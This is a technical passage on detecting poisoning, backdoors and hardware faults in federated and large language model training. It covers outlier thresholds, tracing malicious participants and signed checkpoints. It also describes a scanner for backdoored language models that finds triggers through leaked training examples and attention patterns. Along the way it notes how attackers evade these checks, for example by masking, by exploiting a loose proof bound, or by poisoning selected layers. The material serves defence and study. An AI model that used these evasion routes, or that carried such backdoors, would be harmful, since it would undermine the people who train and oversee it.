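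### Cut-offs taken from the current round

The simplest threshold is a fixed number, such as the cosine limit of 0.5 in CustodianFL. Attackers cannot move it, but it can become outdated. For example, when honest updates have a length of 5, a limit of 8 blocks anything more than 1.6 times the normal length. If honest updates shrink to 0.5 later in training, the same limit admits updates up to 16 times the normal length. Many detectors therefore calculate the threshold from the current round's scores.

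When honest scores follow a bell curve with a known mean and standard deviation, the three-sigma rule flags about 0.13% of them. But in a group of ten that supplies its own mean and standard deviation, it can never flag anyone. Suppose nine participants score 0 and an attacker scores 10y. The mean is y and the sample standard deviation is y√10, so the attacker lies 9y / (y√10) = 2.85 standard deviations above the mean, however large y is. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, cite a general proof that no value in a sample of n can lie more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean. The limit first exceeds 3 with 11 participants. (Some programs divide by n instead of n − 1 when they calculate the standard deviation. The limit is then √(n − 1), which is exactly 3 for ten participants.)

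Several attackers are harder to detect than one, because together they inflate the standard deviation used to detect them. Iglewicz and Hoaglin give an example with eight values between 2.1 and 2.6 and two outliers, 8.2 and 8.3. The outliers are only 1.87 and 1.91 standard deviations above the mean. Statisticians call this masking, and NIST warns that it can happen when someone tests for a single outlier in data that has two or more.

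A larger group does not help if the share of attackers stays the same. When k of n participants have the same extreme score, none of them can lie further above the mean than

√((n − k)(n − 1) / (n · k))

standard deviations. For 10 attackers among 100 participants, this is 2.98. The three-sigma rule will miss all ten, no matter how extreme their score is.

FedMAST scales by the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which resist this inflation. In the example, the two outliers then score about 26, far above the cut-off of 3.5 that Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest. Quartile fences normally lie 1.5 times the interquartile range below the first quartile and above the third. SENTINEL uses an adjustable version. The table compares the rules in a group of ten. Its last column assumes that all the attackers have the same score, far above those of the honest members.

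| Rule | Clean groups in which it flags someone | Attackers it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Three sample standard deviations | 0% | None |
| Quartile fences, multiple of 1.5 | 19.8% | Up to 2 |
| Quartile fences, multiple of 3 | 2.6% | Up to 2 |
| Median and MAD, cut-off 3.5 | Just under 10% | Up to 4 |

The percentages are based on simulations in Iglewicz and Hoaglin's book. They assume a bell curve and count flags for both high and low values. The book describes the 10% as a share of observations, but at this cut-off it makes sense only as a share of groups. The fences flag at least one score in 52% of clean groups of 100 with a multiple of 1.5, and in 0.3% with a multiple of 3. They fail when three in ten participants are attackers because the upper quartile is then an attacker's score. Iglewicz and Hoaglin recommend the median rule and the ordinary fences for picking out values to investigate,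 and warn against treating a value as defective just because it falls outside the fences.

### Calibration on known-honest rounds

An operator can avoid masking by taking the cut-off from earlier rounds that are known to be honest. Given n reference scores from those rounds, the conformal p-value of a new score s is

p = (1 + number of reference scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 reference scores are at least as high as s, then p is 0.005. A coordinator that flags every submission with p ≤ 0.01 will wrongly flag at most 1% of honest submissions on average. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, but honest scores in the live system must follow the same distribution as the reference scores. The method also requires many reference scores, because with n of them p can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1).

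In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that the guaranteed false positive rate is an average over all the reference sets an operator might have collected, whereas a real operator has only one. With 99 reference scores and a 1% target, one operator in 20 would have a false positive rate of about 3% or more. With 999 scores, one in 20 would have a rate of about 1.6% or more. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values, whose guarantee holds with a chosen probability for the operator's own reference set, but these may miss more attackers.

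The operator can also set a target for precision directly. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m participants from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k · q / m, and flags the first k participants. Bates and colleagues prove that the expected share of flagged participants who are honest is then at most q. For 1,000 participants and q = 10%, flagging ten of them requires ten p-values of 0.001 or less, so the operator needs at least 999 reference scores. Flagging a lone attacker requires a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which takes at least 9,999 reference scores.

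It is riskier to merge the p-values into a single test of whether anyone is attacking, because they all depend on the same reference set. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. At the usual setting it should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but the rate is 20.5% when there are three times as many participants as reference scores and both numbers are large.

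The "honest" rounds may also contain a few undetected attackers. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, show that this usually makes a detector too lenient. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reference scores come from attackers and are higher than all the honest ones. With a 2% false-positive target, the coordinator would flag only participants who score above at least 31 of those 50. It would flag almost no honest participants but miss about 61% of new attackers of the same kind. If the attackers' scores were lower than the honest ones, the cut-off would drop and false positives would increase.

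Bashari and colleagues check a limited number of the highest reference scores, for example 50, and delete only the confirmed outliers. Deleting the highest scores without checking them would also remove honest ones, which would raise the false positive rate above its target.

### Whom false positives exclude

An average false positive rate can hide large differences between participants. If a detector never flags 95 of 100 honest participants but flags the other five in 20% of rounds, its average rate is 1%. A rule that expels participants after five flags would almost certainly expel those five within 100 rounds.

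Uneven data cause this pattern. Like the phone user who writes in Finnish, a hospital whose patients or equipment differ from those of other hospitals sends updates that point in an unusual direction. A small dataset also makes updates noisier because fewer examples contribute to them.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) shows that size alone does not determine which participants stand out. Malkani trained simple models on three medical datasets, each divided among four or six real institutions or regions, and measured each participant's influence under different merging rules with no attackers. On heart disease data, the Swiss hospital, which had 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates, and the median gave it 49% of an equal share of influence. On images of skin lesions, the median cut the largest centre, which held 53% of the training images, to 48% of an equal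 share and raised the smallest to more than 150%. Malkani did not test detectors that flag participants, but one that scores distance from the majority would tend to flag the same institutions.

The effect on the model's accuracy varied by method and dataset. On the skin images, accuracy was 49.6% with equal-weight averaging, 44.3% with the median, and 23.2% with Krum. Centered clipping, which shortens updates that lie too far from a reference point, lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. On the heart data, the median raised accuracy by about two points.

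Malkani's control runs, which left out an honest institution, indicate how much a wrongful ban would reduce accuracy. With equal-weight averaging, leaving out the largest hospital lowered accuracy by 8.2 points on the heart data and 10.6 points on the skin images. Accuracy on the excluded institution's own data could fall further, by up to 34.4 points for heart patients and up to 42.0 points for skin images, depending on the merging rule.

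Overall accuracy may not reveal such losses. Suppose 3 of 100 participants in a speech recognition project hold all the recordings of a rare dialect, which makes up 3% of the test data. If the coordinator excludes them and accuracy on the dialect falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only 1.2 points.

Researchers recognise this as a problem of fairness as well as accuracy. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues in which standard robust methods filtered out honest participants with rare data, especially from minority groups. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which a model serves underrepresented participants badly and the system then undervalues their contributions. The impact statement of *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) also acknowledges a trade-off between robustness and inclusivity.

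The conflict is most severe in training methods that deliberately give more weight to participants for whom the model performs poorly. In q-fair learning, each participant multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q. With q = 1, an honest participant with a loss of 2.0 scales its update by four times as much as one with a loss of 0.5, so a length check would flag the participant that the method is meant to help. *FUSE* (2026) uses a small trusted dataset to distinguish this scaling from an attack. In its experiments on three image datasets and one news text dataset, it rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest high-loss submissions.

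### Rescuing wrongly suspected participants: FedSurrogate

Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, try to correct false positives before they affect the model. Their defence against backdoors works as follows:

1. For each layer, the coordinator calculates the average cosine distance between participants' updates. It selects the five layers with the most disagreement, where a backdoor is most likely to show, and clusters the participants on these layers alone. The largest cluster, which must contain a majority, becomes the trusted group. Everyone else is a suspect.
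2. It then compares the participants on a fixed set of middle and late layers. The score measures how well a participant's departure from the average model aligns with the average update, and the coordinator averages it over all rounds so far. Trusted participants with outlying scores become suspects, and suspects with acceptable scores return to the trusted side.
3. For each remaining suspect, the coordinator replaces the selected layers with those of the most similar trusted participant and keeps the other layers.
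4. It averages all the models, with a weight of 1.0 for trusted participants, 0.7 for rescued ones and 0.3 for those with replaced layers.

So a wrongly suspected hospital still contributes something from most of its layers. In one test on photographs, the rescue step raised accuracy by 1.56 points, more than any other component.

Abacha and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets, with 20 participants, four of them malicious, over 100 rounds. Across three backdoor attacks, recall was between 98.8% and 100%, and the backdoors worked in at most 2.1% of attempts. The false positive rates were far below those of FLAME:

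| Dataset | FedSurrogate | FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.1% to 1.2% | 31.9% to 32.0% |
| Clothing | 1.1% to 1.2% | 31.4% to 31.5% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 5.2% to 9.1% | 31.9% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2.3% to 7.9% | 31.9% |

FLAME excludes honest participants at almost the rate it would if its majority group were always as small as its rule allows. That group would have 11 of the 20 participants, which would exclude at least 5 of the 16 honest ones, or 31%. On the 100-class photo dataset, FLAME's model reached 56.8% accuracy and FedSurrogate's reached 66.7%. Plain averaging reached 69.8% but let the backdoors in.

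FedSurrogate's false positive rates are still too high for a system that bans repeat offenders. If errors are independent and the rate is 9.1% per round, a rule that bans participants after five flags would ban about 96% of honest participants within 100 rounds. An attack that poisons only the layers most important to the backdoor raised the false positive rate to 16.4% on the ten-class photographs. The results on that dataset are also inconsistent, since a separate test of the rescue cut-off gives a rate of 3.7% at the chosen setting.

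The rescue rule's cut-off is never higher than the median score of the suspects, so it leaves about half of them or more unrescued in every round, even if all are honest. The published false positive rates come from runs with attackers, so they do not measure how often this happens in runs without them. Anyone who implements the method should also check whether high or low scores indicate honesty. The paper describes high scores as a sign of honesty, but its rules demote participants with unusually high scores and rescue those with low ones.

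### Graded responses

The harm from a false positive depends on how the coordinator responds to a flag, so the threshold can be lower when the response is easy to reverse.

| Response | Effect on an honest participant | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Its data count for less | Send longer updates to compensate, unless the coordinator limits their length |
| Temporary exclusion | The model misses its data for some rounds | Wait, then resume |
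| Human review | Delay, and questions about its data | Continue until the review ends, unless the coordinator suspends it |
| Ban | It loses its influence and perhaps access to the model | Register under another name in an open network |

In the example with 1,000 participants, a participant who triggers a single alarm has a 32% probability of being malicious. This may justify giving the participant a lower weight, but hardly justifies a ban. A second alarm from an independent source of evidence would raise the probability to 96%.

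Bhaskar and colleagues temporarily reduce a participant's weight instead of excluding it, and let stable participants regain trust. This suits a group of hospitals that cannot easily replace a member. It is riskier in an open network, where an attacker can tamper again each time it regains trust.

Human review is useful only if reviewers can keep up. The same example produces about 29 alarms per round, so at half an hour each, one round would take nearly 15 hours to review. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma in computer security. When attackers are rare, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise. A coordinator could lower a participant's weight at once and ask for a review only if more alarms follow within a set period. Reviewers can also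 check for things the scores don't cover, such as a new scanner or a change of labelling software.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

If a false flag costs C_F and a missed attacker costs C_M, flagging is worthwhile when the probability that the participant is malicious exceeds

C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Suppose missing an attacker does 50 units of harm. If lowering an honest participant's weight does 1 unit of harm, the coordinator should lower a participant's weight once the probability that it is an attacker exceeds about 2%. If banning an honest participant does 10 units of harm, the coordinator should ban only when that probability exceeds about 17%.

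To turn this into a threshold, we assume that honest scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that attackers' scores have the same spread around 3.7. The table again uses 10 attackers among 1,000 participants.

| Threshold | False flags | Missed attackers | Total cost, lower weight | Total cost, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 66.1 | 0.1 | 73 | 668 |
| 2.05 | 20.0 | 0.5 | 45 | 225 |
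| 2.5 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 64 | 119 |
| 3.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 122 | 134 |
| 3.5 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 211 | 213 |

Of these thresholds, 2.05 is best for lowering weights and 2.5 is best for bans. Among all possible values, the best threshold for bans is about 2.7, or about 3.3 if only one participant in 1,000 is malicious.

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so an operator should work from measurements:

1. Decide what will happen to a flagged participant, and estimate the cost of each error in the same unit, e.g. points of accuracy or money. Training without one honest participant shows what its exclusion costs. A simulated attack that the detector ignores shows the cost of a miss.
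2. Choose a plausible range for the share of attackers, such as 0.1% to 5%. A single guess would give false confidence.
3. Score honest rounds that played no part in building the detector, along with simulated attacks. Calculate recall and the false positive rate at each candidate threshold.
4. Multiply the expected number of each error by its cost, and choose a threshold that remains affordable across the whole range.
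5. Apply the complete rule, including strikes and their expiry, to honest runs as long as the real one, and count the participants it would ban.
6. List the flag rate of each honest participant. If a few of them account for most of the flags, compare them with their own past or with similar participants, because a higher threshold for everyone would also let more attackers through.

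## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding

An alarm shows that a submission is unusual, but not why. The cause may be an attack, a faulty machine, a software error or honest but unusual data, and each calls for a different response. An investigator should preserve the records, repeat the suspect computation on other hardware, and compare the participant's behavior with its history before deciding how to respond. Meanwhile, the coordinator can lower the participant's weight, which is easy to reverse.

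### Preserving the records

Repeating a training step requires the model checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state), the same data in the same order, and the same random seeds, software version and division of work among machines. The machines must also add up their results in the same order, because computers round after each addition and a different order can change the total. For example, on ordinary hardware, (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 1.

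*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance configures training in advance so that healthy machines produce identical bits from identical inputs. This changed the time per training step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. Without such precautions, a comparison can mislead. In one test, switching between 64 and 128 graphics processors (GPUs) changed the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

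The coordinator should also save the suspect submission, the participant's earlier ones and the machine logs, and stop the system from overwriting old checkpoints. Nobody should restart the suspect machine yet, because a restart can temporarily hide a fault. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GPU with a known memory fault passed every offline test right after a restart, but the fault returned a month later.

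In federated learning, the coordinator cannot save the participants' data, but it can ask each participant for a hash of its dataset before training. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different hash. If a participant later opens its data to an auditor, the auditor can use the hash to check whether the data match what the participant registered, but not whether the participant trained on them.

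### Repeating the computation on other hardware

If a trusted machine reproduces the suspect result exactly, the participant's machine calculated correctly, and the cause lies in the data, the software or the starting model. If the results differ, either the hardware failed or someone changed the result.

A few clean reruns on the suspect machine do not prove that it is working properly. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that 2% failure rate, an investigator needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. Among the faulty GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed, the share of replays with an error ranged from one in 100 million to 100%.

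Standard stress tests are a poor substitute for the real workload, because many faults appear only with particular operations and ranges of numbers. Zheng and colleagues found that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues examined eight faulty machines, and the manufacturer's diagnostic test found only two of them. That sample was biased against the test, because all eight machines had passed such screening before entering service.

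ByteDance's diagnosis system, SDCHunter, therefore replays the original training job:

1. It divides the cluster into two copies that process identical batches, and compares hashes of the values passed between pipeline stages. A mismatch reveals the affected stage, and the operator can remove that copy and resume training.
2. It repeats the step on the suspect machines and on a healthy group, and looks for the first intermediate result that differs. This narrows the search to one GPU.
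3. It replays the same work on that GPU offline to confirm the fault.

Zheng and colleagues report that the system has dealt with 40 incidents. Hashing at the stage boundaries slows the replay by only about 3%, while checking the output of every operation made training almost eight times slower. Detailed monitoring can also hide the fault. When the researchers added it, the error rates of two defective GPUs fell.

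### Deciding between the causes

A participant's history helps to distinguish a new problem from a lasting difference. A hospital whose updates have pointed in an unusual direction since the first round probably has unusual patients. A sudden shift in that direction suggests a new data source, a software change or an attack.

| Finding | Most likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Other machines get a different result, and the suspect machine is sometimes right | Faulty hardware | Replay the real workload on it many times |
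| The anomaly appears on many machines with one software version and disappears with another | Software error | Correct the code and repeat the step |
| Other machines get the same result, the data are genuine, and the participant has always stood out | Unusual data | Compare it with similar participants |
| Other machines get the same result, but labels or readings are false | Poisoned data or an honest mistake | Look for a shared trigger or a favoured label |
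| Other machines get a different result, and the difference repeatedly favours one behaviour | Tampering with the update | Check the logs and look for accomplices |

Hardware faults can look like software bugs, and vice versa. Zheng and colleagues describe a faulty GPU that corrupted a count, and the program later crashed at a correct line of code. Lei and colleagues encountered a bug that made the training software write outside its allotted memory. Repeating a computation then gave a different result, just as if the hardware had failed.

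The cause of an alarm sometimes remains unclear. Lei and colleagues received 21 warnings from a check for extreme values. They traced 11 to GPUs with reproducible faults, and three came during the unstable early phase of training. Six came from a single GPU over a month, but no offline test could reproduce its fault. They do not explain the remaining warning. Intent can also be hard to establish. If an attacker occasionally sends a wrong result and blames the hardware, that excuse is hard to disprove, and an operator cannot tell from false labels alone whether someone falsified them on purpose. The operator can still replace the machine or exclude the data without accusing anyone.

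### Silent data corruption

Most memory in large computers uses error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. These codes do not protect arithmetic, so a worn or defective circuit can return a wrong result without warning, and training continues with it. Lei and colleagues also found one changed bit in memory that the codes had missed.

Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption could affect its training every week or two (cited in Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *TrainSDC*). More recently, Lei and colleagues' detector, AEGIS, found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, such as an invalid loss.

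One check in AEGIS uses a property of matrix multiplication. If C = AB, the sum of each row of C must equal the corresponding row of A multiplied by the row sums of B. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The first row of C is (19, 22), which sums to 41. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and 1 · 11 + 2 · 15 is also 41. If a faulty GPU returns 23 instead of 22, the row sums to 42 and the check fails. Rounding also causes small differences, so AEGIS repeats suspicious calculations before it reports a fault. In production, AEGIS slowed training by just 0.86%, partly because it ran this check on only a sample of the multiplications.

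#### Recomputing the latest step

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits to see how much harm the flips did. They trained LLaMA-type language models, with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on a single GPU. Most flips did not noticeably raise the loss. The harmful ones changed a number's exponent, which sets its order of magnitude, and almost all occurred while the GPU was calculating gradients.

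Their detector measures the typical size of the parameter changes in each group of parameters and takes the largest, R. It flags a step if

ΔR > μ / (α · √ΔG)

ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, μ is the average ΔR during warm-up, ΔG is the increase in the gradient's length, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05, the limit is 10μ if the gradient's length rises by 4 and 2μ if it rises by 100. If the length does not rise, the limit is infinite and this rule cannot raise an alarm. A separate rule flags any gradient whose length is infinite or undefined.

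After an alarm, the system recomputes the latest step. The losses after 10,000 steps were:

| Model size | No faults | Faults | Faults with recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each fault set the unprotected models back about 30 to 40 steps, while detection slowed training by at most about 1%. The test favoured recomputation, because Altenbernd and colleagues switched off the faults while it ran. A real defect may recur, which is a reason to repeat the step on another machine.

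#### Damage behind a normal loss

In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) studied lasting hardware defects. They simulated faults in the circuit design of an Nvidia H100 GPU, recorded the resulting errors and replayed them in 7,664 training runs of two small language models. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a prediction error within 1% of normal. Others crashed, recovered after a spike in the loss or finished with a visibly worse model.

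Another outcome was gradual drift, in which the loss looked normal while the parameters moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. Models with this drift also scored lower on two language tests, which suggests they were worse and not just different. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that the hardware is sound.

Findings differ on where faults do the most harm. Altenbernd and colleagues found the forward pass, in which the model computes its output, fairly robust, whereas Tyagi and colleagues found forward errors among the most damaging. The two groups injected different faults. Altenbernd's group flipped bits in single instructions, while Tyagi's reproduced larger error patterns from simulated hardware. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* used real defective hardware and found a strong link between the damage and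 how stable the training was.

#### Three protections in TrainSDC

TrainSDC uses a different protection for each kind of error:

- It computes the queries and keys twice and compares their fingerprints. These numbers determine which words in a text the model relates to one another. Errors in them barely disturb the loss at first but cause lasting damage.
- At selected layers, it measures how much the size of the values changes and compares each machine with the median of the others. An outlier also identifies the suspect machine.
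- It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before computing gradients and divides the gradients by the same number afterwards. The final update stays the same, but many bit flips now shrink a gradient instead of enlarging it. For a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, one such flip would have multiplied the value by 65,536 and now divides it by 65,536.

Xia and colleagues tested this on models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters and injected a fault in almost every step. When each fault corrupted ten values, the final loss rose by about 0.02 without protection and by less than 0.0001 with it. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, unprotected training failed, while protected training ended within 0.001 of the normal loss. The slowdown was 1.65% for the larger model and 6.76% for the smaller one.

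The two forward checks caught only 71% of forward faults in the larger model and 63% in the smaller, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. The missed faults evidently did little harm. But Xia and colleagues assumed that faults were brief and would not recur when the step was repeated, whereas every incident that Lei and colleagues found came from a persistent defect. If a defect makes the same error twice, the fingerprints match and the comparison misses it. The defects at ByteDance were erratic, so the comparison would probably catch many of them.

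### Tracing a backdoor to its source

A backdoor may come to light only after users find that the finished model misbehaves. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, show how to look for the participants who planted it. Their method, FLForensics, starts from one input that the model misclassifies and estimates how much each participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer. The influence of participant i is

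sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ · ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ) · uᵢₜ

Here x is the misclassified input, y the wrong label, wₜ the shared model in round t, uᵢₜ the participant's update and αₜ the step size. The gradient ∇ℓ measures how the loss for that label changes with each parameter. A positive score means the participant's updates made the wrong label more likely.

Honest participants can score high too. Suppose a sticker is the trigger that makes the model label a dog as a cat. An honest participant with many cat photos pushes the model towards "cat" in general. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, s′, from an input without the trigger, such as an ordinary cat photo or a random image.

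| Participant | Score for the stickered dog (s) | Score for the other input (s′) | s′ / s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Honest, many cat photos | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Honest, few cat photos | −0.1 | 0.1 | – |

The method groups participants with similar scores and sets aside groups whose average s is not positive. It then flags each remaining group whose ratio is at or below the combined ratio of all the remaining groups. Here the combined ratio is 2.0 / 3.5 = 0.57, and only the attacker's ratio is below it.

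This rule always flags at least one group if any group has a positive average, because the lowest ratio cannot exceed the combined ratio. An investigator must therefore first establish that the error comes from a backdoor. Otherwise the method will flag honest participants for an ordinary mistake.

The coordinator must have saved the shared model, the step size and every participant's update, at least for some rounds. With 100 participants, 50 saved rounds and four bytes per parameter, this takes about 20 gigabytes for a model of one million parameters and about 20 terabytes for one billion. Saving fewer rounds takes less storage but may miss an attacker who acted only in the unsaved rounds, so the choice of rounds should be unpredictable. The updates can also reveal private information, a concern Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

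### Rolling back to a clean checkpoint

After finding the cause, the operator removes it and returns to a checkpoint from before the damage, which may be much older than the latest one. Zheng and colleagues estimate that when a GPU's errors visibly affect the loss in only 0.01% of steps, about 10,000 steps pass before anyone notices, and at least ten checkpoints are affected by then. If tracing identifies an attacker, the safest choice is a checkpoint from before the attacker's first contribution.

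The checkpoint must include the optimiser's state as well as the parameters, because restoring clean parameters with a corrupt optimiser state would bring back part of the damage. The optimiser turns gradients into parameter changes and keeps running averages of past gradients. In a common setting, one of these averages retains 37% of a corrupted value after 1,000 steps.

The operator then retrains without the faulty machine or the attacker's updates, and withdraws any released copies derived from the corrupt checkpoint. FedRecover can shorten the retraining. Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning avoids the rollback, but someone has to verify that the backdoor is gone.

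### Signed checkpoints and file hashes

Hashes show whether a checkpoint has changed since the coordinator saved it. The coordinator computes a hash for each file and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, hash their own copy and compare the results. If the signed hash for a file begins with 9f3a, and two hospitals get the same hash but a third gets one beginning with 41c7, the third hospital's copy has changed. Large models are stored in many files, so separate hashes also show which part changed.

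The secret key must not be on the training server, where an intruder could use it to sign an altered model. Each signed record should contain the hash of the previous record, so nobody can rewrite an old record without invalidating the later ones. Compressing or converting a model also changes its hash, so an authorised conversion needs a new signature.

A hash cannot reveal a backdoor learned in training, because the backdoor is already in the parameters when the coordinator computes the hash. The signature on such a model is valid. There is no list of clean models' hashes to compare it with, since two untampered runs with different random seeds produce different parameters. Repeating a fully recorded run should reproduce the same hash, but if the training data was poisoned, it will also reproduce the backdoor.

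### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Finding a backdoor in a correctly signed file requires an examination of the model's behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, present a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three signals:

- **Leaked training examples.** Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. When the input consists only of the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message, a model may reproduce some of them, including the trigger.
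- **Unusual attention and certainty.** The words of a trigger attend mainly to one another and hardly to the rest of the prompt. The model's output also becomes far less varied, because the trigger forces a particular response.
- **Tolerance of inexact triggers.** Part of a trigger, or a slightly altered version, often activates the backdoor too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact wording.

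The scanner extracts memorised text, collects recurring fragments and tests which of them produce these patterns. It runs the model without retraining it. In the main test it detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%.

The scanner requires the model files, so an outsider cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted through a pipeline stage is probably harder to find because it makes a model comply with many different harmful requests. After a positive result, the investigator still needs the training records to identify who planted the backdoor.

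## Detecting tampering when updates are hidden or the coordinator is not trusted

Most of the methods described so far require the coordinator to read each participant's update, but an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Suppose a neuron in a model's first layer computes w · x + b from a patient record x, and the loss rises by δ for each unit increase in the neuron's output. The gradient is δx for the weights w and δ for the constant b. If a participant trains on the single record (2, 6, 4) and δ is 0.5, it sends (1, 3, 2) and 0.5. Dividing (1, 3, 2) by 0.5 recovers the complete record. With several records in a batch, the division gives only a mixture of them.

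Secure aggregation protects participants' records by revealing only the sum of their updates to the coordinator, which means the coordinator can no longer score each update individually. Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, attribute this conflict to opposite assumptions about who might misbehave. Research on privacy assumes that participants follow the protocol but the coordinator may try to learn their data, while research on poisoning assumes that the coordinator is trustworthy but participants may not be.

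### How pairwise masks hide an update

In the usual form of secure aggregation, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One of them adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Ghodsi, Javaheripi and colleagues (2022), in *zPROBE*, write the masked update from participant i as

vᵢ = uᵢ + rᵢ − Σ(j<i) mᵢⱼ + Σ(j>i) mᵢⱼ

Here mᵢⱼ is the mask that i shares with j, and rᵢ is an extra mask, which the example below omits. The example uses the three updates from the first section, +0.10, +0.12 and −5.00, written in hundredths. Adding or subtracting 10,000 where necessary keeps all results between 0 and 9,999, and numbers in the upper half of that range represent negative ones.

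| Participant | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | + 3,471 + 8,206 | 1,687 |
| 2 | 12 | − 3,471 + 1,950 | 8,491 |
| 3 (hostile) | −500 | − 8,206 − 1,950 | 9,344 |

The values sent add up to 19,522, which is 9,522 modulo 10,000 and represents −478. This is also the sum of the three updates, because each mask is added once and subtracted once. If the third participant had sent an honest +0.08, its masked value would have been 9,852, which looks just as random as 9,344. The coordinator may notice that the merged model has got worse, but it can't tell which participant is responsible.

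The extra mask rᵢ is needed because participants can drop out. If participant 2 disconnects before sending anything, its pairwise masks remain in the other two values and make the sum wrong. Each participant therefore splits its secrets into shares beforehand and gives one to each of the others. The coordinator collects enough shares to rebuild the pairwise masks of those who dropped out and the extra masks of those who stayed. It must never obtain both for the same participant, because it could then read a message that arrived late.

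The sum can still reveal an update. If participants 1 and 2 tell the coordinator their updates, it can subtract them from −478 to get the third. A coordinator that registers enough fake participants can do this without anyone's help.

### Proving that an update is short

A participant can let the coordinator check a hidden update by sending a zero-knowledge proof, which proves one statement about the update and reveals nothing else. The participant first sends a commitment, which hides the update from the coordinator and prevents the participant from changing it later. A common type, the Pedersen commitment, uses a random number r to hide a number u as gᵘhʳ. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, so the coordinator can combine all the commitments and open only the total.

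The simplest useful statement is that the update's length does not exceed a bound B. RoFL and ACORN prove this exactly. RiseFL, by Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, estimates the length instead, which takes far less computation:

1. The participant commits to its update u.
2. The coordinator announces a random number. Everyone combines it with the participants' public keys and derives the same k random vectors from the result, so nobody can pick convenient ones.
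3. The participant multiplies u by each vector, which gives k numbers, and proves that their squares add up to no more than a limit. On average this sum is k times the squared length of u.

The limit is high enough that an update within the bound B fails with a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸, but slightly longer updates can also pass. With k = 1,000, an update of up to 1.2B very likely passes, while one of 1.4B or more almost certainly fails. Zhu and colleagues calculate that an attacker who exploits this can do 24% more damage on average than under an exact check, or 8% more with k = 9,000.

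They also measured the computation required for one round with 100 participants and a 100,000-parameter model, using a single processor thread. EIFFeL is an older system in which participants check one another's proofs.

| System | Time per participant | Coordinator's time | Traffic per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
| ACORN | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
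| RiseFL | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

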